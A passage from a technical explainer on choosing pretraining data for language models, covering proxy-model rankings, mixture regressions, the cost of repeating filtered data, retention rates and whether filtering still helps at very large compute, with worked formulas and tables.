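How easily small models could predict the ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC-Easy, they could do so with about 100,000 times less compute than the target run. MMLU was also fairly easy to predict, while HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, took much more compute. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, was hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted the ranking better than chance were partly trained one-billion-parameter models.

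A benchmark is useful for comparing recipes if score differences between recipes are large compared with those between runs of the same recipe. Suppose two recipes' true scores differ by one point, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. Comparing one run of each then gives the right order 76% of the time. Halving the standard deviation or doubling the difference raises this to 92%. In DataDecide, MMLU scores varied little between runs, and ARC-Easy scores varied widely across recipes.

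Small models can also give a clearer signal if the team measures the probability they assign to the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 10%. Better data triples the probability of the correct answer to 6%, but the model's accuracy doesn't change because it still picks the wrong answer.

On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, ranking recipes by the small models' accuracy was little better than guessing, but ranking them by the probability the models assigned to a correct solution gave a decision accuracy of about 80%. With this kind of measure, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and both programming benchmarks using 0.01% of the target compute, roughly the compute used for the 10-million-parameter proxy in the table above.

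Once a proxy used more than about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy tended to predict the ranking of datasets better than the probability of the correct answer did. A model may give the correct answer a high probability only because it has seen text on the subject. On several tasks, the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, predicted the ranking about as well as the probability of the correct answer alone.

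### Why a ranking can flip

DataDecide fixes the training settings for each model size, whatever the recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this isn't how companies use data. Typically a data team picks a recipe, and a separate training team then tunes the settings to suit it. The best recipe is therefore the one with the lowest loss after tuning:

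choose i to minimise min over λ of ℓ(Dᵢ, λ)

where Dᵢ is the dataset from recipe i, λ stands for the training settings, and ℓ is the loss on the target.

Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version of it with stricter limits on repeated text, using two similar and reasonable learning rates. DCLM gave a lower loss and higher benchmark accuracy at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate. They suggest that more repetitive data trains better at a lower learning rate. Changing the batch size, the weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters during training) or the number of tokens per parameter affected the rankings less.

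A more exact version of the earlier gradient estimate shows how this can happen. After one step of gradient descent on a dataset with gradient g, the target loss changes by approximately

−η g_T · g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

where η is the learning rate, g_T is the target gradient and H describes the curvature of the target loss. The first term is the dot product used by TracIn. The second is the curvature term, which measures how much of the benefit is lost because the slope changes during the step. It grows with the square of the learning rate, so it matters little at low rates and can dominate at high ones.

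Suppose that dataset A has a dot product of 8 and a curvature gᵀHg of 1,200, while B has 6 and 400:

| Learning rate | Change in target loss with A | Change in target loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.008 + 0.0006 = −0.0074 | −0.006 + 0.0002 = −0.0058 | A |
| 0.005 | −0.04 + 0.015 = −0.025 | −0.03 + 0.005 = −0.025 | Equal |
| 0.01 | −0.08 + 0.06 = −0.02 | −0.06 + 0.02 = −0.04 | B |

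#### A very low learning rate

Wang and colleagues address this by training the proxies with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, one or two orders of magnitude below the usual values. The proxies then learn slowly and perform poorly, but the team needs only the ranking of datasets they produce. For a given model, the ranking at a very low rate closely matched the ranking after tuning. Rankings at very low rates also hardly changed between small and large models.

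Wang and colleagues prove a version of this result for random feature models, simple networks that train only their last layer. If the network is wide enough and trains for long enough at a low enough learning rate, two datasets rank in the same order as they would with an infinitely wide network. If the learning rate is too low, however, the model learns too little for the datasets to differ. The proof doesn't cover language models, so the support for using the method on them comes from experiments.

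The main experiment compared 23 recipes. Ten were mixtures of parts of the Pile, three were existing web datasets, six mixed high-scoring and low-scoring web text in different proportions, and four were versions of DCLM with different limits on repetition. Wang and colleagues tuned the large models separately for each recipe, which helped bring the project to more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the correlation between a 125-million-parameter proxy and a one-billion-parameter target rose above 0.95.

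If the scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, and 0.95 to about 90%. Accuracy at standard rates is therefore close to DataDecide's 80%, and the lower rate removes about half of the mistakes. Choosing a recipe with standard proxies could leave the large model's loss more than 0.25 above the best available, which is much more than most selection methods improve on random text.

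The 23 recipes may have been fairly easy to rank, because the target was held-out text from the Pile and ten of the recipes came from the Pile. Wang and colleagues argue that training at a low learning rate mainly measures how closely the training data resemble the target text, which clearly favors a mixture of Pile sources. Low rates also improved most rankings on ordinary benchmarks, so resemblance to the Pile is not the only reason they help. But a proxy that has barely learned anything may be a poor guide to data whose value appears late in training, such as the difficult text in Nishida and colleagues' results.

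The largest target models had one billion parameters, and no run repeated its data. A team can check its own proxies by comparing its best few recipes again, once with a different seed and once with half the learning rate. If either change reverses the order, the original ranking is weak evidence.

### Learning the mixing weights

Ranking works for a short list of recipes, but there are too many ways to divide a training set among its sources to test them all. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) trained a 280-million-parameter proxy model and, during training, gave more weight to the sources on which it performed worst relative to a reference model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the resulting weights needed 75,000 steps to reach the accuracy that took 200,000 steps with the Pile's default weights.

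*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained 512 tiny models, each on a different random data mixture, and fitted a regression to predict loss from the proportions of data in each mixture. The regression's ranking of 64 new mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of one-billion-parameter models trained on them.

Later methods mostly follow the RegMix pattern. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested its details while choosing data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained small proxy models and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and compared the resulting rankings. Proxies with 15 million parameters or more gave rank correlations of about 0.9, while one-million-parameter proxies gave 0.73. RegMix describes its proxies as having one million parameters, but Chen and colleagues found from its public code that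 they had closer to 15 million.

The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of sources. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs for m sources, or 75 for the 24 web topics in their main tests. They fit a separate formula for each benchmark task:

predicted loss = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_m p_m)

where p₁ to p_m are the weights, which add up to one, and the regression finds c and the a's.

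For example, suppose there are two sources, code and prose, and p is the share of code. The fitted losses are 0.4 + exp(−2p) on a programming task and 0.6 + exp(−(1 − p)) on a reading task. Each task on its own would be best served by a single source, but their average is lowest at p = 0.56:

| Share of code | Programming loss | Reading loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
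| 20% | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 56% | 0.73 | 1.24 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0.54 | 1.60 | 1.07 |

The pool may not contain enough code for this mixture. Chen and colleagues therefore require p_j ≤ kN_j/R, where N_j is the number of tokens available from source j, R is the length of the large run in tokens, and k is the maximum number of passes over any source. If the pool has 50 billion tokens of code, the run uses 1 trillion tokens and k is 4, code can make up at most 20% of the mixture. The best allowed mixture then has an average loss of 1.06.

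The mixture with the lowest predicted loss was not the best in practice. Because the regression makes errors, searching for the lowest prediction favors mixtures whose loss it underestimates. Adding a penalty for moving far from the sources' natural proportions led to mixtures with higher predicted loss, but the large models trained on them were better.

Teams also keep adding and revising sources, and each change would mean repeating the whole procedure. Chen and colleagues save runs by freezing the relative weights of the unchanged sources and recomputing the rest. Over five updates that ended with 64 sources, this took 74% fewer proxy runs and kept 95% of the improvement. A one-billion-parameter model trained on their best mixture matched one trained on the sources' natural proportions in about a third of the training steps. Much of this gain probably came from adding code and mathematics,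 which were well represented among the 52 test tasks. By their rule, a full set of proxies for 64 sources takes 195 runs, which together use about 18% as much compute as the large run.

### Marin's pipeline

The pipeline that Held describes, built for an open project called Marin, uses the same approach with many more categories:

1. Collect 152 open datasets, with 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens.
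2. Remove duplicates across the whole collection, which discards 2.13 trillion tokens, and then remove documents containing benchmark answers. About 23.1 trillion tokens remain.
3. Sort the documents into the 200 combinations of topic and quality band described earlier, called buckets. Embeddings determine the topic, and a trained scorer determines the band. The bands have separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics, so the scorer never has to rank a program against an essay.
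4. Train just over 1,000 small models, each with a different set of sampling weights for the buckets, and test them on benchmarks.
5. Fit a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the 200 weights, and use it to set the weights for the large run.

An ordinary quality filter applies one ranking to everything. The regression could show that average pages about chemistry help more than excellent pages about celebrities, or that the lowest quality band helps for one topic but not another. Its estimates come from the effect on trained models, but the classifier still determines which documents share a bucket. If good and bad pages share a bucket, no choice of weights can separate them.

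Chen and colleagues' rule would require 603 runs for 200 buckets, so Held's 1,000 runs look sufficient. However, Chen and colleagues tested the rule with at most 24 sources and one type of regression. A team can check the regression directly by holding back some of the proxy runs, fitting the regression to the others, and measuring how well it predicts the ones left out. To test whether choices based on the regression carry over to larger models, the team also has to train larger models on a few of the mixtures.

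### Data that the large run will repeat

Because a proxy run is short, it can show the value of a text but miss the harm from repeating it in the full run. An average bucket in Marin's collection has about 116 billion tokens. At a weight of 5%, a 10-trillion-token run would go through that bucket more than four times, while a 3-billion-token proxy run would train on about a thousandth of it.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the effect by mixing web text with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with only 117 million tokens. They judged mixtures by the loss on held-out WikiText. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture had 15% WikiText, or about five passes through it. With a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture was all WikiText, because that took only two passes. A team that chose its mixture for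 the longer run from the shorter one would therefore have wrongly left out the web text.

Their remedy is to shrink the datasets along with the run. If a run has T tokens, a share h of them comes from a dataset with n tokens, and both T and n are divided by S, the number of passes stays the same:

(T/S)h / (n/S) = Th/n

With S = 16, the proxy uses 7.3 million tokens of WikiText in a run of 234 million tokens. When WikiText makes up 15% of the run, the proxy again makes about five passes over it. The best share of web text in these short runs was within 0.10 of the right answer, compared with an error of 0.85 without the correction. Results were similar with medical abstracts in place of WikiText, with an error of 0.15 with the correction and 0.70 without it.

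The method failed for a 30-million-parameter model, whose best mixture repeated WikiText about 24 times. A sixteenth of the dataset was too little text to repeat that often. At 1.17 billion parameters, extrapolating from uncorrected runs of three or four lengths was more accurate than the method, but testing one mixture this way used 44% of the large run's tokens with three lengths and 94% with four. A single short run uses only 6%, but each mixture needs its own, so testing ten would take over 60%.

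Zhou and colleagues tested at most three sources. When they combined WikiText, medical abstracts and web text, runs at one shortened length were not enough to find a good mixture, but extrapolating from runs at two shortened lengths found the best mixture for a 757-million-parameter model. In a collection like Marin's, shrinking every bucket by the same factor would preserve all 200 repetition rates, but the smallest buckets might have almost nothing left. Capping repetition, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids the worst mixtures but requires choosing a cap.

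### Abilities that small models lack

Small runs also can't compare recipes on tasks that small models can't do. On two mathematics benchmarks in DataDecide, decision accuracy stayed close to chance, even when Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models by the probability they gave the correct answer. It rose above 80% only when the large models were scored the same way. The small runs could therefore predict which recipe would make a large model give correct solutions a higher probability, but not which would help it solve more problems. The large models, at one billion parameters, probably solve so few problems that ranking them by accuracy gives mostly noise.

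Larger models can also respond to data in new ways, such as by treating a translation as a near-repeat. DataDecide and Wang and colleagues' experiments both stop at one billion parameters, so neither tests for such changes in larger models. Going from 150 million to one billion parameters in DataDecide multiplies the compute by about 50. Training Llama 3 8B took roughly 1,000 times as much compute as DataDecide's one-billion-parameter run, and the best filter may change over that range.

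Before a very large run, a team can keep the two or three recipes that scored best in the proxy runs and train a medium-sized model on each. This takes more compute, but it protects against small ranking errors among those recipes, and the medium-sized models may do some tasks that the proxies couldn't. It doesn't help if the proxies have already eliminated the best recipe. A team that cares about mathematics or programming might therefore keep one recipe rich in that material even if its proxy scored slightly worse.

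## Deciding how much data to keep when it must be repeated

A filter's threshold determines both how good the training text is and how much is left. Suppose a team has a pool of 10 trillion tokens and plans to train on 10 trillion. If it keeps everything, the model trains on each document once. If it keeps the best tenth, the average document is better, but the model has to go through the set ten times. The right fraction to keep therefore depends on how quickly text loses value with each repetition.

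### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured this loss of value by training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. Some trained on fresh text and others made several passes through a smaller set. Their formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before it. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximate as

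D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the effective size of the dataset, the number of fresh tokens of the same kind that would train the model equally well. From 182 of their runs, they estimated the constant R* at about 15.4, which makes each pass worth about 94% of the one before.

For the 3.8-trillion-token DCLM training set, four epochs means three repeats, so R is 3 and the effective size is 3.8 + 3.8 × 15.4 × (1 − 0.823), or 14.2 trillion. The same calculation for other numbers of epochs gives:

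| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 15.2 trillion | 14.2 trillion | 93% |
| 10 | 38 trillion | 29.7 trillion | 78% |
| 16 | 60.8 trillion | 40.2 trillion | 66% |
| 40 | 152 trillion | 57.6 trillion | 38% |

The effective size can't exceed about 62 trillion tokens, however long the run. The first few repeats do little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the results as negligible harm up to about four epochs, meaningful gains up to about 16, and none after 40.

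The formula uses the number of distinct tokens, which can be much smaller than the total. Fang and colleagues found that near copies made up 33% of one version of the DCLM training set and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. If 83% of the 3.8 trillion tokens were near copies, only about 650 billion would be distinct. Four epochs would then be more than 23 passes through the distinct text, and the effective size would be about 8 trillion tokens instead of 14.2 trillion. This estimate treats near copies as exact repeats, so it probably overstates the loss.

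### When repetition does harm

Extra passes over the data can make a model worse, but in this formula they can at worst add nothing. The loss of some of Muennighoff and colleagues' own models, including ones trained for 44 epochs, began to rise midway through training.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added this harm to the loss formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula counts repeated tokens as fresh and then adds a penalty for overfitting:

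L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P R N/U

N is the number of parameters, and P is a constant that depends on the training settings. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. Even this version fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published results better than their own formula did.

The two formulas can give very different model sizes and epoch counts. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while a fuller version of the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had the lower perplexity, 17.73 compared with 19.34. They attribute the difference between the formulas to the 2023 formula's basic constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from another group's runs. The estimate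 of R* relied on the same constants, so the effective sizes in the table are approximate.

The penalty for repetition should matter less for large datasets. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had 4.4 parameters per distinct token, whereas a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 3.8 trillion distinct tokens would have 0.018. By the simplest formula, which nobody has tested at that size, each repeat would add about 1/240 as much to the larger model's loss.

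Stronger weight decay also reduces the penalty. Raising it to ten times the standard value cut P by about 70%, but slightly raised the loss of models trained for a single epoch. Stronger weight decay therefore helps only when the data is repeated enough for the smaller penalty to outweigh that increase.

### A crossover in image-text models

Knowing how much repetition hurts training doesn't tell a team whether to use a stricter filter. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, gave the first clear example of a filter that helped in short runs and hurt in long ones. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. The filter kept roughly the top 10% of pairs, ranked by how similar an existing CLIP model rated the image and caption.

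After 128 million training samples, or ten passes through the filtered set, filtering had raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. The advantage was gone by about 450 million samples, and beyond that the unfiltered pool gave better results. At 450 million samples, the model trained on filtered data had used each pair more than 30 times, while the model trained on the full pool had used each pair only three or four times.

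Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a model of decaying utility. For fresh data, the error after n samples is

y = a n^b + d

where d is the error that no amount of data can remove, and b is a negative exponent that measures how useful the data is. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls. With repeated data, they assume that b shrinks by half every τ passes:

b on pass k = b × (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ)

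They divided the pool into tenths by quality and trained separately on each of the best four. The best tenth had an exponent of −0.18 and the fourth-best had −0.10. After four passes, the best tenth had become less useful than fresh data from the fourth-best. A half-life of about four passes would produce this pattern. The best tenth's exponent would be −0.107 on the fourth pass, still slightly better than the fourth-best's −0.10, and −0.09 on the fifth. The fifth pass increases the number of samples by a quarter, so it would remove 2.0% of the remaining reducible error, compared with 2.2% for the same amount of fresh data from the fourth-best tenth.

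They then used the measurements from the separate tenths to predict how training on combinations would turn out. For accuracy on ImageNet, it was best to use the top 10% of the pool for training runs of up to about 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% after that. The first switch comes after about eight passes through the top tenth, and the second after about 14 passes through the top fifth.

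These numbers don't carry over directly to language models, because CLIP learns by comparing each image with many captions and language models don't train on such comparisons. Doubling CLIP's dataset quadruples the number of possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the crossover could therefore come much later in a larger pool.

Muennighoff and colleagues ran a small test of filtering text and repeating what was left, using 4.2-billion-parameter models trained on 84 billion tokens. Training for about two passes on the quarter of the pool with the lowest perplexity improved average results on 19 language tasks. Removing every document with a 100-character overlap left 21 billion tokens, and training on those for four passes brought no improvement.

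### Ten passes through the best tenth

Fang and colleagues made a more direct comparison using DCLM, whose classifier keeps the best 10% of a larger set that has gone through only simple cleaning rules. They trained models on either ten passes through the filtered set or one pass through the larger set, so the total number of tokens was the same. The filtered set gave better results at several compute budgets, but only when they raised the weight decay.

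The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens. The table gives their average scores on 22 tasks after different numbers of passes through filtered data:

| Epochs | Default weight decay | Twice the default | Three times the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With default weight decay, training for ten epochs instead of one lowered the score by 6.1 points. Doubling the weight decay recovered 3.4 of those points. Fang and colleagues suggest multiplying the default weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of epochs, or about 3.2 for ten epochs. But in their table, twice the default did better than three times, so it is safer to test a few values than to rely on the rule.

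This is a demanding test of repetition because the ten-epoch model had only 25 billion distinct tokens, or two per parameter. When models were trained on more tokens per parameter, the filtered data could be repeated more times before losing its advantage over the larger set. Better datasets kept their lead because they started ahead, not because they could be repeated more than worse ones.

Fang and colleagues say their result doesn't mean the filtered set is always better. If compute is much more plentiful than data, they expect many passes through the filtered set to do worse than a couple of passes through the larger one. Their comparison allowed only one pass through the larger set, whose data would have been nearly as valuable on a second pass.

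They also tried repeating the best documents more often than the rest. They built several training sets of 138 billion tokens from 280 billion tokens that contained many duplicates. When the number of copies rose steadily with a document's quality score, up to five, the average was 41.2. It was 40.4 when every document above a threshold got five copies, and also when the best documents were included once each and the whole set was repeated about three times. The gain is small, but a gradual scale avoids treating documents just above and just below a threshold very differently.

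### Larger models prefer looser filters

Even without repetition, the best retention rate can rise with compute. Mizrahi and colleagues tested this with BETR, their method of ranking documents by similarity to benchmark questions. They trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC, never repeating any text, and fitted scaling laws to the results. The best of the four rates was 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 10% at around 10²² and 30% at 10²³. They summarise the trend as

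best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the training compute in FLOPs. Each sixteenfold increase in compute doubles the share to keep. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 22% at 10²³, slightly different from the results above because the experiment included only four rates.

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that small models need stricter selection, while larger ones can learn from noisier but more varied text. The result at 10²³ FLOPs is an extrapolation, since the largest run in the fit used about 6 × 10²¹. The trend also depends on the pool. On DCLM's web text, the exponent was 0.14 instead of 0.25, and the predicted best rate at 10²³ FLOPs was only about 10%.

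Much of the change seems to come from model size. When they fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and increased only the number of training tokens D, the best percentage followed

0.26 × D^0.13

This gives about 7% for 140 billion tokens and 13% for 15 trillion. A developer who trains a small model for a very long time should therefore keep less than the first formula suggests, if there is enough text to avoid repetition. By contrast, Mohri and colleagues argue for dropping all filters when there is enough compute.

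### Setting a retention rate

These results suggest a procedure for choosing a rate from the size of the model, the token budget and the size of the pool:

1. Remove near copies from the pool and count the tokens that remain.
2. Estimate the best rate without repetition, using Mizrahi and colleagues' formulas as a rough guide. Repetition makes strict filters less attractive, so the final rate will usually be at least this high.
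3. List several candidate rates. For each, calculate the number of distinct tokens, the number of passes and the effective size.
4. Train small models on each candidate set without repeating any text. Measure how many tokens of unfiltered text would match one token of filtered text for a model of the same size.
5. Multiply this number by the effective size, and keep the two rates with the highest results.
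6. Train a medium-sized model at each of these two rates, testing more than one weight decay. Shrink the datasets along with the run, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, to keep the number of passes the same.

Suppose a team wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and has a pool of 500 billion distinct tokens. The formula for a fixed model size suggests keeping about 9% without repetition. In the table, the effective sizes come from Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, while the values per token are made up to stand for the results of the small runs:

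| Share kept | Distinct tokens | Passes | Effective tokens | Value per token | Equivalent unfiltered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 billion | 40 | 379 billion | 2.1 | 796 billion |
| 10% | 50 billion | 20 | 596 billion | 1.9 | 1,130 billion |
| 20% | 100 billion | 10 | 781 billion | 1.6 | 1,250 billion |
| 40% | 200 billion | 5 | 904 billion | 1.3 | 1,180 billion |
| 100% | 500 billion | 2 | 984 billion | 1.0 | 984 billion |

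Keeping 20% is best, although the top 5% has the most valuable text. By the same calculation, keeping 10% would be best for a run of only 300 billion tokens and would need six passes.

The 20% and 40% rates are close enough that the team should test both with the medium-sized model. If they tie, there are two reasons to lean towards 40%. The values per token come from small models, and the advantage of strict filtering may shrink in a larger one. The effective sizes also leave out the overfitting penalty. In Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula, that penalty is proportional to the number of repeats divided by the number of distinct tokens, so it is about 4.5 times as large at 20% as at 40%, and 17 times as large at 5% as at 20%.

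#### A mixture instead of a threshold

In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) approach the same case differently. They divide the pool into quality bands and predict the loss from how much information the model gains from each band. Better bands have more information per token, and the gain from each band levels off as the model repeats it. They fitted the formula to 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On new mixtures and on models of up to 7 billion parameters, its loss predictions were off by 0.15% on average.

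For a 7-billion-parameter model and a pool of 500 billion tokens, they used the formula to find the best mixture for runs of different lengths. The table gives each band's share of the training tokens and the number of passes this implies:

| Training tokens | Top 5% of the pool | Next 15% | Next 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 55% (6.6 passes) | 44% (1.8 passes) | Under 1% |
| 500 billion | 50% (9.9 passes) | 49% (3.3 passes) | Under 1% |
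| 800 billion | 44% (14 passes) | 43% (4.6 passes) | 13% (1 pass) |
| 1 trillion | 40% (15.8 passes) | 39% (5.2 passes) | 21% (2.1 passes) |

In the shorter runs, almost all the text comes from the top 20% of the pool. At 1 trillion tokens, the mixture uses the top 40% but repeats the best text most often. For a smaller model with 1.2 billion parameters, the best mixture at 1 trillion tokens comes almost entirely from the top 20%.

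The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Liu and colleagues considered only mixtures in which each band's share was at least as large as that of the band below it. The first two bands have nearly equal shares in three of the four rows, which suggests that this rule limited the second band's share. Without it, the formula might have given fewer passes through the top 5%. On 25 new mixtures for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.76, which is high enough to rule out poor mixtures but not to distinguish between mixtures with similar losses.

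### Signs that a filter is too strict

The clearest warning of memorisation during a run is a growing gap between the training loss and the loss on held-out text from the same filtered set. The two should be close in the first epoch, because every batch is new. If the training loss keeps falling in later epochs while the held-out loss levels off or rises, the model is memorising the set. The held-out text must have no near copies in the training set, or the gap will look smaller than it is.

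A large benefit from extra weight decay is another sign of the same problem. In Fang and colleagues' results, doubling weight decay helped more as the number of epochs increased. Weight decay can make heavy repetition less harmful, but the ten-epoch model still scored 2.7 points below the best single-epoch one.

A team can also compare the strict filter with a looser one at several training lengths. Each model should finish its own learning-rate schedule. If the strict filter's lead shrinks steadily with more passes, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the team can estimate when the lead will disappear and check whether the planned run goes beyond that point.

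The most direct test is to replace a fifth of the repeated tokens with fresh text from just below the threshold, keeping the total number of tokens the same. If the model does as well or better on the target, the threshold is too high.

Before lowering the filter's threshold, the team can look for another kind of good text, such as code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of their models' training text with Python code and found no drop in average performance on language tasks. Adding code could therefore double the training data without changing the filter, but scores fell quickly when code replaced more than half of the text.

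## Checking whether filtering still helps at very large compute

If the best filter gets looser as compute grows, then with enough compute the best filter may be none at all. Mohri and colleagues tested this directly. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool and used DCLM's own code to make five filtered versions of it:

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
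| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition within a document | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All the simple cleaning rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Cleaning rules, deduplication and quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The sample is small so that researchers can study what happens when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. Training a very large model repeatedly on 240 trillion tokens would be too expensive for anyone.

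Mohri and colleagues trained models on each version for many different lengths of time. Every run had its own full learning-rate schedule and tuned weight decay, so that poor tuning wouldn't put repeated data at a disadvantage. In total, their experiments used models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters and took over 20,000 GPU-hours. They mainly measured average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia (a set of synthetic educational texts). All three are much cleaner than raw web text, which should favor the filters.

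A 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample still trailed those trained with the four looser filters after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes, and showed no sign of catching up. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions, and larger models needed fewer steps to reach that point.

Early in training, a model learns faster from filtered text because more of it resembles the test text. But the filtered set is small, so the model soon starts repeating it. By 11 billion training tokens, a model has gone through the full sample 16 times and the 87-million-token filtered set about 126 times. At that point it learns almost nothing more from the filtered set, but it can still learn from the full sample if it has enough capacity.

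Because 14 million tokens might be too little text to test DCLM's full pipeline, Mohri and colleagues gave that filter 100 million tokens, seven times its normal share. The unfiltered sample and the looser filters still beat it when the models were large enough and trained for long enough.

### Adding junk on purpose

To see how bad text must be before it does lasting harm, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they took Common Crawl documents from outside the sample and shuffled the words in each. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as much shuffled text as real text.

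Adding either shuffled text or random strings raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model. At 330 million parameters, models trained with added shuffled text overtook the model trained on the plain sample after about 11 billion tokens. The exception was the eightfold mixture, which was still improving at 100 billion tokens but had not caught up. Random strings did almost no harm to larger models, and a small amount helped slightly.

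Shuffled text can help because it still shows which words occur together. A model that sees "France" and "Paris" in the same jumbled document learns that they may be connected. The extra text also reduces repetition. With twice as much shuffled text as real text, the model goes through the real text five or six times instead of 16 over 11 billion tokens. Random strings reduce repetition in the same way but mostly failed to beat the plain sample, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the content of the shuffled documents.

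The model also has to identify which kind of document it is processing, which it can't do when predicting the first token because there is no earlier text to use. The model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage only on that token.

### Why a larger model can ignore junk

Mohri and colleagues explain the pattern with a much simpler model, which predicts a list of numbers y by multiplying an input x by a matrix. The matrix has rank r, meaning that it can store at most r independent patterns, so r plays the part of model size. The data come from several tasks, each with its own pattern. Inputs from different tasks never overlap, so the input always reveals the task. The lowest error the model can reach is

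σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

Here σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A pattern is stronger if it occurs more often. The model learns the r strongest patterns and misses the rest.

Suppose 40% of the data is useful text and 60% is junk, and each contains one pattern, with squared strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. A rank-one model learns the junk pattern and gets the useful text entirely wrong, for an error of 0.4. Filtering out the junk lets it learn the useful pattern instead. A rank-two model learns both patterns, so filtering does not help it.

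The proof assumes unlimited data. It explains why junk stops harming large models, but not why rejected pages help or why the benefit takes so many passes to appear. The proof also assumes that the input reveals the task, which would not hold for a page of false claims written like an encyclopedia article.

#### False content

Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to remain harmful however large the model is. A model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. They analyse this case by treating the model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. If p is the share of those examples that are right, filtering lowers the loss by

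−log(p + (1 − p)q)

where q is the share of wrong examples the filter keeps, divided by the share of right ones it keeps. Filtering helps only if q is below one.

If 95% of the relevant pages are right, a filter that keeps 10% of the right pages and 5% of the wrong ones has a q of 0.5 and lowers the loss by only 0.025. If half of the pages were right, the same filter would lower it by 0.29. A strict filter aimed at style could easily keep a larger share of the wrong pages than of the right ones by accident. If it kept 4% of the wrong pages and 2% of the right ones, it would raise the loss by 0.05 when 95% of the pages are right.

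To estimate how much of the web is wrong, they searched Common Crawl for pages matching MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it. The figures were 2.03 and 0.14 in astronomy, and 5.89 and zero in world religions. By this count, at least 92% of the pages that took a position were right in each subject. However, they chose subjects with rare keywords, and pages that use rare technical terms are probably more accurate than pages about diets or vaccines.

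### How the crossing point grows

The full pool is about 360,000 times larger than the sample, so the result matters for real training only if it holds at larger scales. Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with pools of up to 10 billion tokens, using only the 13% filter because the runs took a lot of compute. For each model size and pool size, they looked for the crossing point, the number of training tokens at which training on the unfiltered pool gives a lower loss than training on the filtered pool does at any length.

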